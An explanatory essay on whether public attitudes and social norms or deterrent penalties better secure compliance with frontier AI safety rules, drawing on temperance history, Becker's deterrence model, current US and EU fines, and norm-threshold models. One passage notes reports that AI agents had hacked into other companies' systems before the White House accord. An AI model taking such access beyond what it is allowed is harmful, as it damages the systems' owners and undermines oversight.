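# Public attitudes and binding AI safety rules, compared with deterrence

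## What is being compared, and what would count as attitudes coming first?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. A government that wants those companies to take precautions can pass a binding rule, meaning a legal duty backed by a public authority, and threaten to penalize anyone who breaks it. Scholars of law and sociology have long asked whether such a rule works better once people already expect one another to take the precaution. Earlier generations debated this question about alcohol, religious toleration and race relations.

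In the United States in autumn 2026, there was a wide gap between public opinion and federal law on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). But the newest federal instrument on frontier safety at the start of October, the White House accord of 29 September, was voluntary and had no legal force (*Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Hindustan Times).

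### Attitudes, norms and rules

The table gives the basic terms, with one running example from a public park and one from AI. The AI examples do not describe current practice.

| Term | Meaning | In a park | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | What a person favours or disapproves of, whatever others think | A resident dislikes dog mess on the grass | An engineer thinks outsiders should test a model before its release |
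| Social norm, descriptive side | What people in a group do | Most owners clean up after their dogs | Most developers let outsiders test new models |
| Social norm, injunctive side | What people in a group approve of | Most owners think badly of someone who walks on | Most researchers think badly of a developer that skips the tests |
| Social sanction | A cost or reward that other people impose without the law | A neighbour stops greeting the offender | Researchers turn down jobs at the developer |
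| Social suasion | Changing conduct through persuasion, example, approval and disapproval instead of legal penalty | Residents hand out bags and talk to owners | A developer publishes its test results and urges rivals to do the same |
| Deterrence | Preventing an act by threatening a cost greater than the gain from it | A fine that outweighs the bother of cleaning up | A fine that outweighs the profit from an early release |
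| Binding rule | A legal duty that a public authority backs | A by-law, with a warden who enforces it | A statute that requires testing, with a regulator who can inspect |

A social norm in the full sense is a rule that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. A common attitude alone does not create one, since every owner in the park could privately dislike the mess and still leave it if each assumes that nobody else minds. Norms also belong to particular groups. In 2023 a large majority of American voters told a pollster that they wanted AI development to slow down, but a few months earlier hardly anyone in the technology industry had been willing to say so, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. A view can therefore be common among the public but hard to voice among the people whose conduct a rule would govern.

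An agreement's verbs help distinguish a binding rule from a voluntary commitment. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States notes that the pact's signatories "believe" companies "should" adopt controls. A government lawyer would want "will" or "shall", because nobody can show that a company has broken a "should". But even a promise that uses "shall" remains voluntary if no authority can act on a breach. The committee's own agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

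Deterrence and binding rules are also easy to confuse. A threatened fine deters through its expected penalty, the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. But people also obey laws for other reasons, such as agreeing with the duty or fearing what colleagues would think of them. The relevant comparison is therefore between two binding rules with the same text and fines, one backed by a norm among the people it covers and the other backed only by its penalties.

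### Getting a rule passed and getting it obeyed

A norm could help get a rule passed (adoption) or help get it followed (compliance), and people arguing about public opinion often switch between the two. Adoption depends on legislators and on whoever can reward or punish them, while compliance depends on the people the rule binds.

The people who support a rule and the people who must follow it are roughly the same in the park, but not in frontier AI. Tens of millions of voters may favour a testing requirement while the executives of half a dozen companies regard it as a nuisance. A change in public attitudes might get the statute passed but do little for compliance afterwards, unless the public's view reaches the companies through customers, investors or their own staff. Conversely, engineers who think it disgraceful to skip a safety test may hold their employer to testing even without a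 statute.

The American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol in the nineteenth century, shows how wide the gap between adopting a law and complying with it can be. Maine's governor signed a ban on making and selling alcoholic drink on 2 June 1851, according to American Heritage's *The First Prohibition Law* (2026). An attempt five years earlier had contained loopholes, weak penalties and little means of enforcement. The new act was much tougher, but sellers still found ways round it. Twelve more states passed similar laws within four years. The historian Charles Postel's *The Political Chaos and Unexpected Activism of the Post-Civil War Era* describes how weak enforcement left the liquor trade in business, and how the poor results led many voters and legislators to reconsider. In Maine itself, Irish workers rioted in Portland in 1855, and the state repealed the law the following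 year, according to the textbook chapter *The Temperance Movement*.

### Moral suasion, legal suasion and the limits of law

Temperance campaigners had terms for the two sides of this dispute. "Moral suasion" meant winning drinkers over by argument, example and signed pledges of abstinence, while "legal suasion" meant using the law. The minister Lyman Beecher, in sermons of the 1820s, wanted spirits removed from lawful commerce, but he expected "a correct and efficient public sentiment" to bring this about. He blamed buyers for creating the demand and asked the temperate to stop buying. Abraham Lincoln, speaking to a temperance society in Illinois in 1842, credited the movement's recent gains to reformed drinkers who told their own stories. He thought denouncing drinkers and sellers had been "impolitic and unjust", since people are slow to join those who attack them.

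After Maine's success, the *American Temperance Magazine* answered that "moral suasion is moral balderdash", partly because nobody can reason with a drunk man. It also argued that even if persuasion could sober the drinker, only a legal command would make the seller give up his profits. This second argument has held up better, and it applies to any trade in which the person who must change would lose money by changing.

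The facts are less clear than either side supposed. *The Temperance Movement* concludes that moral suasion failed to reduce drinking significantly, which is why campaigners turned to law. But common estimates put American consumption at about seven gallons of alcohol a head in 1830 and a little over three in 1840, a decade before the Maine Law, so state prohibition cannot have caused the fall. The pledges may not have caused it either, because a severe economic depression began in 1837 and poorer people buy less drink.

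The claim that law cannot get ahead of custom is usually attributed to the American sociologist William Graham Sumner and his book *Folkways* (1906), often in the words "stateways cannot change folkways". Sumner never wrote that sentence, as the American Historical Association (2012) pointed out after a search for the citation found nothing. He wrote that "legislation cannot make mores", where mores are the customs that a group believes to be right and good for its welfare. He was writing about relations between Black and white southerners after the Civil War, and he thought that attempts to control those relations by statute had been futile.

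In context, Sumner's position is narrower than the slogan. In *An American Dilemma*, the economist Gunnar Myrdal (1944) quotes him as saying that legislation, "to be strong, must be consistent with the mores", and that "slow and long-continued effort" can change the mores by small steps. The first remark is more about whether people obey a law than whether it is adopted. Sumner argued, for example, that rural and urban people had different customs, so a liquor law made by one group would not succeed when applied to the other. *Law and Social Change* goes further and argues that Sumner was setting out the conditions under which law can change behaviour. On its reading, a law is most likely to work when it governs outward conduct, because people can always perform a prescribed act even if they cannot feel a prescribed emotion.

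Myrdal disagreed with Sumner, whose view he saw as a modern version of the laissez-faire doctrine of a natural order. Under that doctrine, a law is unnecessary if it agrees with the natural order and fails if it conflicts with it. Sumner's theory also can't be tested unless someone measures customs before a law passes. Otherwise, his followers can say that every law that worked matched the customs and every law that failed did not.

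The jurist A. V. Dicey (1919) argued in *Lectures on the Relation between Law and Public Opinion*, first published in 1905, that legislation in nineteenth-century England closely followed public opinion. He said law might not follow opinion elsewhere, because a people might have no opinion about changing its laws, a ruler such as Peter the Great might impose his own, or a country might lack a legislature able to act on what the public wanted. He observed that federal legislation in the United States "does not lend itself easily to large and sudden changes". Even in England, the opinion that counted was that of the majority of citizens who took an effective part in public life, a smaller group than the population a modern poll samples.

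Dicey also thought that opinion changed the law slowly. He argued that legislators form their convictions when young and reach power in middle age, so the opinion that changes the law is often twenty or thirty years old. Jeremy Bentham published his case against the usury laws in 1787, and Parliament repealed them entirely in 1854, when his school was already losing ground. Dicey thought that laws shaped opinion too. He wrote that they are "the cause, at least, as much as the effect of legislative opinion", because every statute lends prestige to the principle behind it.

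### Four sequences, and the evidence that would separate them

Dicey's history contains examples of every order in which attitudes and law can change. Free trade is the clearest case of attitudes changing first. Adam Smith made the argument for it in 1776, statesmen and then agitators took it up, and England fully accepted the policy in 1846.

Law can also come first, and a rule adopted without public support may last or be repealed. Dicey regarded the Roman Catholic Relief Act of 1829 as the work of an enlightened governing class acting against popular prejudice, and it lasted. Parliament repealed an eighteenth-century act to ease the naturalisation of Jews in the next session because of popular clamour.

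Attitudes and law may instead change together, each influencing the other. The Divorce Act of 1857 spread the idea that marriage is a contract, and later statutes gave married women control of their property. Belief in women's legal equality grew alongside both. Dicey found it difficult to say whether this opinion had done more to produce the laws or the laws had done more to produce the opinion.

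The remaining possibility is that a shock drives both public opinion and legislation. In his example, robbers garrotted a member of Parliament, the public demanded flogging for the crime, and an act of 1863 provided it. Opinion and legislation agreed that year, but a single event had moved both. The same may be true of AI in 2026. The Hindustan Times noted that the White House accord followed reports that AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Such incidents can raise public concern and prompt official action in the same month without the concern causing the action.

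Real cases may fit more than one of these descriptions. The repeal of the tariff on imported grain came after seventy years of argument, so attitudes seem to have come first, but Dicey also says that the Irish famine made suspending the tariff a plain necessity. We cannot tell from the dates alone how much the argument and the famine each contributed.

Three kinds of evidence can do better. One is a survey taken before the law and repeated in the same words. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a possible baseline for AI. In July 2023, 72% of 1,001 American voters preferred slowing its development, according to a YouGov survey for a think tank that favours caution. Showing that attitudes changed would require at least one more survey with the same question. The AP-NORC poll of 2026, in which 64% called AI development too fast, is not comparable because it asked a different question and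 surveyed all adults instead of voters. Both polls also asked what respondents themselves want. To detect a norm, a pollster would have to ask what they think others do and approve of.

Comparing places with and without a law helps separate its effect from trends already under way. Suppose that 40% of firms in each of two states follow some precaution, one state then makes it compulsory, and five years later the figures are 60% there and 55% in the other state. The share rose 20 points with the law and 15 points without it, so the law accounts for at most 5 points, and only if the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That condition is hard to meet because legislatures tend to pass laws where support is already strong. The comparison is harder still for frontier AI because there are few companies, and one that changes its testing to satisfy a single state will probably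 use the same procedure everywhere, so the law also affects the states used for comparison.

Attitudes may also have come first if people change their conduct before enforcement begins, since fear of a current penalty cannot explain the change. Expecting a future penalty still might, because a company that sees a statute coming has reason to prepare early. Campaigners for a law are also usually trying to change minds at the same time. The most telling change is therefore one that starts before a bill has any prospect of passing.

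Attitudes count as coming first if expectations shifted before a law was anticipated, if they shifted more in places that later legislated than in similar places that did not, and if no common shock explains the pattern. That would support a claim about adoption. A claim about compliance requires comparing people bound by the rule who held the norm with those bound by it who did not, under the same inspection and penalties.

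## How far can penalties alone hold AI developers to a rule?

A fine can work on people who do not care what others think of them. A developer that thinks a testing requirement is pointless will still run the tests if skipping them would cost more than it saves. Deterrence therefore seems to avoid the need to change attitudes, which is slow, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when it should succeed.

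### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He wanted a theory of crime that needed no special account of the criminal mind. For a company that is indifferent to risk, his model comes down to one comparison. The company breaks the rule when its gain is larger than the expected penalty:

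G > p × F

where G is the gain, and p and F are the chance and the size of the punishment. Suppose that skipping a test saves $5 million and the fine is $20 million. The company will run the test only if it thinks it has more than a one in four chance of paying the fine.

Under this formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it. Becker saw that this makes rare but enormous fines look cheap, because raising the chance takes investigators, lawyers and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. A government could in principle catch one offender in a thousand, fine that one more than a thousand times the gain, and save most of the cost of enforcement. Becker thought the same saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly but caught so few offenders.

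Research on crime gives little support to that strategy. Durlauf and Nagin found overwhelming evidence that sanctions deter in a range of settings, but little evidence that harsher punishments deter much more than milder ones. Nagin reached a similar view in a 2013 review. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of that review, says that the chance of being caught deters far more than the punishment. A visible police officer influences a would-be offender more than a new law that lengthens sentences, partly because offenders know little about the sentences for particular crimes.

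Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. Apprehension is only one of several steps covered by Becker's p. For an AI developer, someone has to notice the breach, the news has to reach the regulator, and the regulator has to prove the case and choose to pursue it. If each of those three steps happens half the time, p is 12.5%, even though insiders notice half of all breaches.

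This evidence comes more from burglars and drivers than from companies, so it may not apply to AI developers. In Becker's model, certainty of punishment deters more than severity only for people who enjoy risk, while severity should deter more for people who dislike it. Certainty would also appear to matter more if offenders didn't know the penalties. A company with a large legal department doesn't obviously enjoy risk and is unlikely to be unaware of the penalties, so the size of a fine may matter more to a developer than to a burglar. But the expected fine is still p times F, and if a company is confident that nobody will find out, no fine it could afford to pay will deter it.

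### What the present fines amount to

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a statement that violates the law, or departing from its own published safety framework. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fines can be much larger under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, which allows up to 3% of a general-purpose model provider's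 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These sums can be compared with a large developer's revenue. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue run rate was $65 billion a year. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Maximum fine | Time the company needs to take in that much revenue | Expected penalty if p is 50% | If p is 10% | If p is 1% |
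|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, each violation; New York, first violation) | 8 minutes | $500,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 24 minutes | $1.5 million | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| $1.95 billion (EU, 3% of turnover) | 11 days | $975 million | $195 million | $19.5 million |

Comparing a fine with revenue shows only its scale, because in the deterrence model a company weighs the expected penalty against its gain from the breach. Suppose that skipping a required step lets the company release an AI model early and earn an extra $20 million in profit. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain, and the state would have to prove more than twenty separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain. A fine at the European maximum would deter the company if the chance of punishment were just above 1%. If the early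 release were worth $200 million, that chance would have to be just over 10%.

The European fine is less certain than the table suggests. The Act sets the maximum as a percentage of turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far below a fast-growing company's current annual rate. A developer that took in $10 billion last year would face a maximum fine of $300 million, however much it was earning by now, and a regulator may impose much less. Even so, a 3% fine would take 60% of a year's profit from a company that keeps 5% of its revenue as profit, and a company making a loss would have to get the money from its investors.

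A fine can also grow with the cost of the project. An earlier California bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If the computing power cost $500 million, the first fine could reach $50 million. A company that stood to gain $20 million by breaking the rule would comply if it thought its chance of being fined that amount was above 40%.

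Other parts of these laws affect p, the chance of punishment. SB 53 requires developers to tell employees who assess critical safety risks about their whistleblower rights, which makes breaches more likely to come to light. Some late changes to the bill made detection less likely. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that contractors were removed from the whistleblower protections. Developers also no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally and instead send the state confidential summaries, so outsiders are less likely to spot problems with those models. In New York, only the attorney general can bring a case. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that harmed individuals have no right to sue under the act, so the chance of punishment depends heavily on the staff and priorities of one office.

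### Harm larger than the company

A developer with $65 billion in revenue can pay any fine in the table, but a large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than everything it owns could cover. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The actual harm could be far greater than that minimum.

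Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay all it owes for harm it caused. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained how this weakens deterrence. Someone with assets of $30,000 has the same reason to avoid an accident that would cost $100,000 as one that would cost $30,000, because he loses everything in either case. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely, because the utility itself could lose no more than $100 million.

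The effect of penalties depends on the kind of liability. Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $30 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But if the developer has $20 billion, it can lose no more than that, and the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $20 million. Under strict liability, where the developer pays for any harm it causes, it will skip the precaution.

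A negligence rule does better here, because a developer that takes proper care owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Spending the $30 million on the precaution then removes its entire expected loss of $40 million, a two-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 billion. Shavell shows that this advantage disappears when assets fall far enough. With $10 billion, the same developer would expect to lose only $20 million and would skip the precaution under either rule. Negligence also requires a court to determine what proper care would have been, which is hard when developers themselves disagree about how to test a new model.

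This limit also undermines a policy of rare, heavy fines. If the authorities catch one breach in a hundred, a company worth $20 billion faces an expected penalty of at most $200 million, however large a fine the law sets.

The problem is most severe when a catastrophe is irreversible. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* considers proposals to ban artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, by defining it as whatever could lead to human extinction. Such a ban could apply only after the event, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The author also fears that companies would treat ordinary fines as a cost of doing business, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law.

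### Acting before the harm

The usual reply is that a legislature can require the precaution itself and punish anyone who omits it, whether or not harm follows. The same lawyer points out that European data protection law already works this way, since a company can be fined for inadequate security without any deliberate breach. Nuclear agreements use measurable thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. An AI rule would need something equally definite, such as a model's demonstrated ability to copy itself without help. Finding a threshold that corresponds to the danger is much harder for software than for plutonium, and companies will design around a poor one.

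Licensing and pre-release approval go further because they change what the authorities have to detect. A regulator has to find out what happened inside a company to punish a skipped test, but it can punish an unlicensed release once it notices the product on sale, so p is close to 1 for unlicensed releases. This advantage disappears if the company uses a dangerous model internally and never sells it. Regular audits could help there by giving outsiders a reason to look inside the company. Shavell accepted that direct safety regulation helps when firms cannot pay for the harm they might cause, but he saw two limits to it. The regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a firm that takes them still does not pay for the expected harm from its activity, so too many firms may take the activity up.

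Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay that expected cost through its premiums. This works well if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and charge accordingly, but it makes things worse if the insurer can't. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy. Without the policy, the utility would risk its own $200 million. With it, the utility may cut safety inspections that its insurer cannot check. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An insurer could probably confirm that an AI developer ran a particular test, but it would struggle to judge whether the test was any good. Insurers also have limited assets, so the largest disasters would bankrupt them too.

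A government could instead require developers to own enough assets to cover the harm they might cause. This would shut out firms that could pay for the expected loss but not the worst case, and in frontier AI it would favour the largest companies. Extending liability to a parent company or shareholders makes their assets available to pay for harm, and it reduces risk if they can control what the developer does.

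Criminal liability can deter people who are not worried about money. An executive may accept a fine that shareholders will pay but refuse to risk prison. Shavell regarded the threat of prison as useful but expensive for society to carry out. The evidence on crime also suggests that a long sentence will do little to deter executives who doubt that anyone will catch them.

### A rule that everyone obeys and that still backfires

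Even perfect compliance does not guarantee a safer product if the rule applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) built a mathematical model of two firms. A creator builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue, the creator invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add.

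To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose customers pay 4 for each unit of safety in a finished product, and two firms split this equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 1 unit costs 1 and adding 2 units costs 4. Without regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2.

| Rule | Safety added by the creator | Safety of the finished product | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
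|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist's product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Creator must reach 1.1 and specialist 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

A minimum of 1.8 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeded 1.8 without the rule. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 on its own if necessary, so it stops investing, and the specialist does all the work for a much smaller profit. Minimums for both firms prevent this. They also leave both firms better off, because each benefits from extra investment by the other and the rule guarantees that investment.

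Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs in a wide range of cases in which the creator would have invested in safety anyway and the specialist would have made a profit. They also simulate one creator and three specialists, where firms invest in performance as well as safety. In that simulation, a minimum for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three uses.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, safety is a single number that everyone can measure, the creator moves first and correctly predicts the specialist's response, and in the simplest version customers pay more for every increase in safety. Catastrophes often harm people who never bought the product, so the market may not reward a developer for reducing the risk. The model also assumes that firms comply with the minimum. The warning applies mainly to proposals that regulate only the uses of AI.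 California and New York place their duties on the developers of frontier models, so their laws are not the kind that backfires in the model.

### Deterrence between states

A national fine cannot restrain a foreign government that is building its own system. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states might restrain one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argue that a state on the verge of building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people in almost every field, would threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals, they argue, would sabotage the project rather than accept defeat, for instance through cyberattacks on its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to race ahead. The three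 think the United States should prepare by improving its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign projects. They also want tighter control over AI chips and less dependence on Taiwan for making them.

In Becker's terms, sabotage has an advantage over a fine because it takes away the gain itself, however large, and does so before the dangerous system exists. But a high probability of punishment, Becker's p, is at least as hard to secure as in domestic law. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a very similar arrangement and argue that it stays stable only while states can see and damage one another's projects. Seeing and damaging them are both probably easy now, when training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that may change.

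Security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model yet weak enough for rival governments to get in. A state that felt threatened would have strong reason to improve its defences until the arrangement stopped working.

Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war as high, because a victim of sabotage may retaliate. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally agreed halt to dangerous AI development, so they are judging MAIM against an alternative they prefer but admit is hard to achieve. Escalation is a danger regardless of that preference, because no common authority decides which projects are dangerous enough to attack, and a government could strike a harmless one by mistake. MAIM might slow a race between states, but it sets no testing requirements for companies.

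### What the model takes as given

In his essay, Becker asks which probability of punishment (p) and size of penalty (F) a society should choose to minimize the total cost of crime and law enforcement. He does not explain why a legislature would choose them, even when an economist can show that a larger fine would deter more breaches. In California, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, and New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

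Officials must then be willing to impose the penalty. Becker noticed that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think a punishment is too severe, in which case raising the penalty lowers the chance of punishment. If a legislature doubles a fine from $1 billion to $2 billion and the chance of punishment falls from 10% to 4%, the expected penalty drops from $100 million to $80 million. A regulator might similarly hesitate to bankrupt a developer if hospitals and government departments use its models every day.

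Becker's model does include attitudes. He made the number of offences depend on p, F and a third variable that covers everything else, including a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act". He remarked that education might make people more law-abiding and so reduce offences without any change in the penalties. But he treated that willingness as set outside the model and did not try to explain what would change it.

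## How does a social norm form, and when does it change suddenly?

Becker took people's willingness to break a rule as given. Research on social norms explains part of it by what people believe about one another. An engineer who thinks a safety test is a waste of time may still run it because everyone else does, and because she expects her colleagues to think badly of her if she doesn't. These beliefs about other people can stay the same for decades while private opinion shifts, and then change within months.

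### What people have to believe

The philosopher Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by the expectations and preferences of the people who follow it. For example, if the rule is that developers let outsiders test a new AI model before release, an engineer must know the rule and recognise that it applies to her model. She must believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough people expect her to follow it (a normative expectation). She must also prefer to follow the rule if she holds both beliefs. Some people must also believe that others may reward or punish them.

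"Enough" varies from person to person. One engineer may want to see half her colleagues comply, and another nearly all of them. According to *The Rules We Live By*, the book's opening chapter, a norm exists once enough people would follow it under those conditions, even if nobody follows it now because nobody expects anyone else to.

Changing private attitudes may not change behavior. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, and each will refuse to approve an untested model if she thinks at least half of her colleagues would refuse too. At first, 30 of them privately disapprove of skipping the test. After a near miss the number rises to 80, but nobody discusses it. Each engineer still thinks only 30 or so would object, so all 100 approve the next untested model. The engineers could learn about the 80 from an anonymous survey, but they would act differently only if they took their colleagues'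 disapproval as a sign that those colleagues would also refuse.

Bicchieri gives the example of a country where bribing officials is widespread and tolerated, even though the law forbids it and many people condemn corruption. We could not tell whether someone there will pay a bribe just from knowing that he condemns bribery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people's beliefs about what is right match their behaviour only if they prefer to conform when others do and believe that others will.

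People can also accept a norm and still avoid its demands. An anthropologist who studied the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, reported that they recognised a duty to return favours and share food. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help, and they hunted alone and in secret. An AI developer could similarly avoid a norm about testing before release by keeping its most capable model for internal use.

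### Esteem and the cost of going first

Norms matter most when following a rule is costly. The table shows one company's payoffs when it and a rival each decide whether to run an expensive test. The first two rows are the standard prisoner's dilemma. The last row adds a norm under which a company loses 2 points of standing if it skips the test when its rival runs it.

| The company's choice | Rival tests | Rival skips |
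|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 0 |
| Skip, no norm | 4 | 1 |
| Skip, with the norm | 2 | 1 |

Without the norm, each company does better by skipping tests whatever its rival does, so both skip and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by testing. With the norm, each does better by matching its rival. Both testing and both skipping are then stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Bicchieri describes norms in general as turning conflicts of interest into coordination problems. Norms can change suddenly because a change in expectations can move everyone from one stable outcome to the other while their preferences stay the same.

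Someone has to impose that loss of 2 points, and rebuking a colleague is unpleasant. McAdams (1997), in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, describes norms as regularities that people feel obliged to follow from an inner sense of duty, fear of penalties outside the law, or both. He argued that the desire for esteem can produce a norm even if nobody makes an effort to punish anyone. People care what others think of them, and thinking less of someone takes almost no effort.

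Esteem has this effect only if people broadly agree that the conduct deserves approval or disapproval, there is some chance that others will notice it, and people know both of these things. The attitude behind a norm need not be strong. *Norms in Law and Economics* notes that it can range from a sense of moral obligation to simple approval or disapproval. The pressure also grows as the norm spreads. A developer that doesn't publish its test results stands out more when nine in ten developers publish theirs than when only one in ten does.

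Esteem has an advantage over a fine because an engineer who skips a test loses standing as soon as her colleagues know, even if no regulator ever finds out. But esteem does not always encourage safety, since an engineer who holds up a release loses standing in a team that admires speed.

### One person in a hundred

People differ in how many others must act before they will. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or share a person's threshold, and showed how much a group's behavior depends on the exact mix of thresholds. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. Then two people are rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

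If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a radical mob and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does.

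The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of the crowd has joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next round. The process stops when the share who have joined equals the share whose thresholds are at or below that level.

Granovetter found similar jumps when he replaced the artificial uniform spread of thresholds from 0 to 99 with a bell-shaped one. He kept the average threshold at 25 out of 100 and varied only how widely people differed. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to about six. Just above that value, the number jumped to nearly 100. A poll that measured only the average threshold would have missed the cause, because the average stayed the same.

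Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose the thresholds in a city are evenly spread from 0% to 99%, and random crowds of 100 gather on different days. About 37% of those crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. Another 14% or so will contain one such person but nobody willing to be second. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may produce dozens.

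### Five companies and a rule

The same arithmetic applies to companies deciding whether to accept a rule. Suppose five AI companies, A to E, are considering a promise to let outsiders test each new model, and each will accept if a certain number of the others already have.

| Thresholds of A, B, C, D and E | Average threshold | Companies that accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
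| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the second row, B will accept the rule only if two other companies do, instead of one, and the number of companies accepting falls from five to one. In the fourth row, D and E are much more willing to accept than in the second, but still only A does. Persuading B to join with just one other company would bring in all five. The companies in the last row are the most willing on average, yet none of them accepts the rule.

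*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone to join. At every level of participation short of the whole group, the number of people with thresholds at or below that level must exceed the level itself. In the second row, this condition fails at level 1 because only A has a threshold of 1 or less.

The model also becomes less fragile if people sometimes depart from their thresholds. In simulations, a little randomness in individual behaviour made the group's outcome more predictable, because someone occasionally acted early and filled a gap between thresholds. The effect was much stronger in larger groups. It may therefore help a profession with thousands of members more than a group of five companies, where it could take a long time for one to act early by chance.

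The five need not wait if they can commit together. If they all sign on the same day, each on condition that the others do, each joins four others, which is enough to meet every threshold in the table. A statute that binds all five at once also removes the risk of going first, although some of them might comply only because of the penalties.

### Hidden opinions

So far we have assumed that thresholds are fixed and that everyone can see who has acted. In practice, people often misjudge what others think or hide their own views.

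Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. *The Rules We Live By* cites a survey from the early 1970s in which all the landlords interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A norm that most people dislike can survive this way because each person takes others' compliance as proof that they believe in it. Someone who privately objects may conclude that she is alone and keep quiet, which strengthens everyone else's impression that others support the norm.

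The economist Timur Kuran studied people who hide their views because they fear the consequences, which he called preference falsification. Ross and Wang (2025) explain in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* that people in his model weigh what they gain by speaking honestly against the effect on their reputation. Suppose that speaking out lowers a person's standing by 10 units when nobody else has spoken, and by 1 unit less for every tenth of the group that has. Someone who values honesty at 7 units will speak once three-tenths of the group have spoken. The people in Kuran's model therefore have thresholds, like those in Granovetter's. Those who value honesty most speak first, which reduces the harm to the next person's reputation, and at some point staying silent becomes worse for people than speaking.

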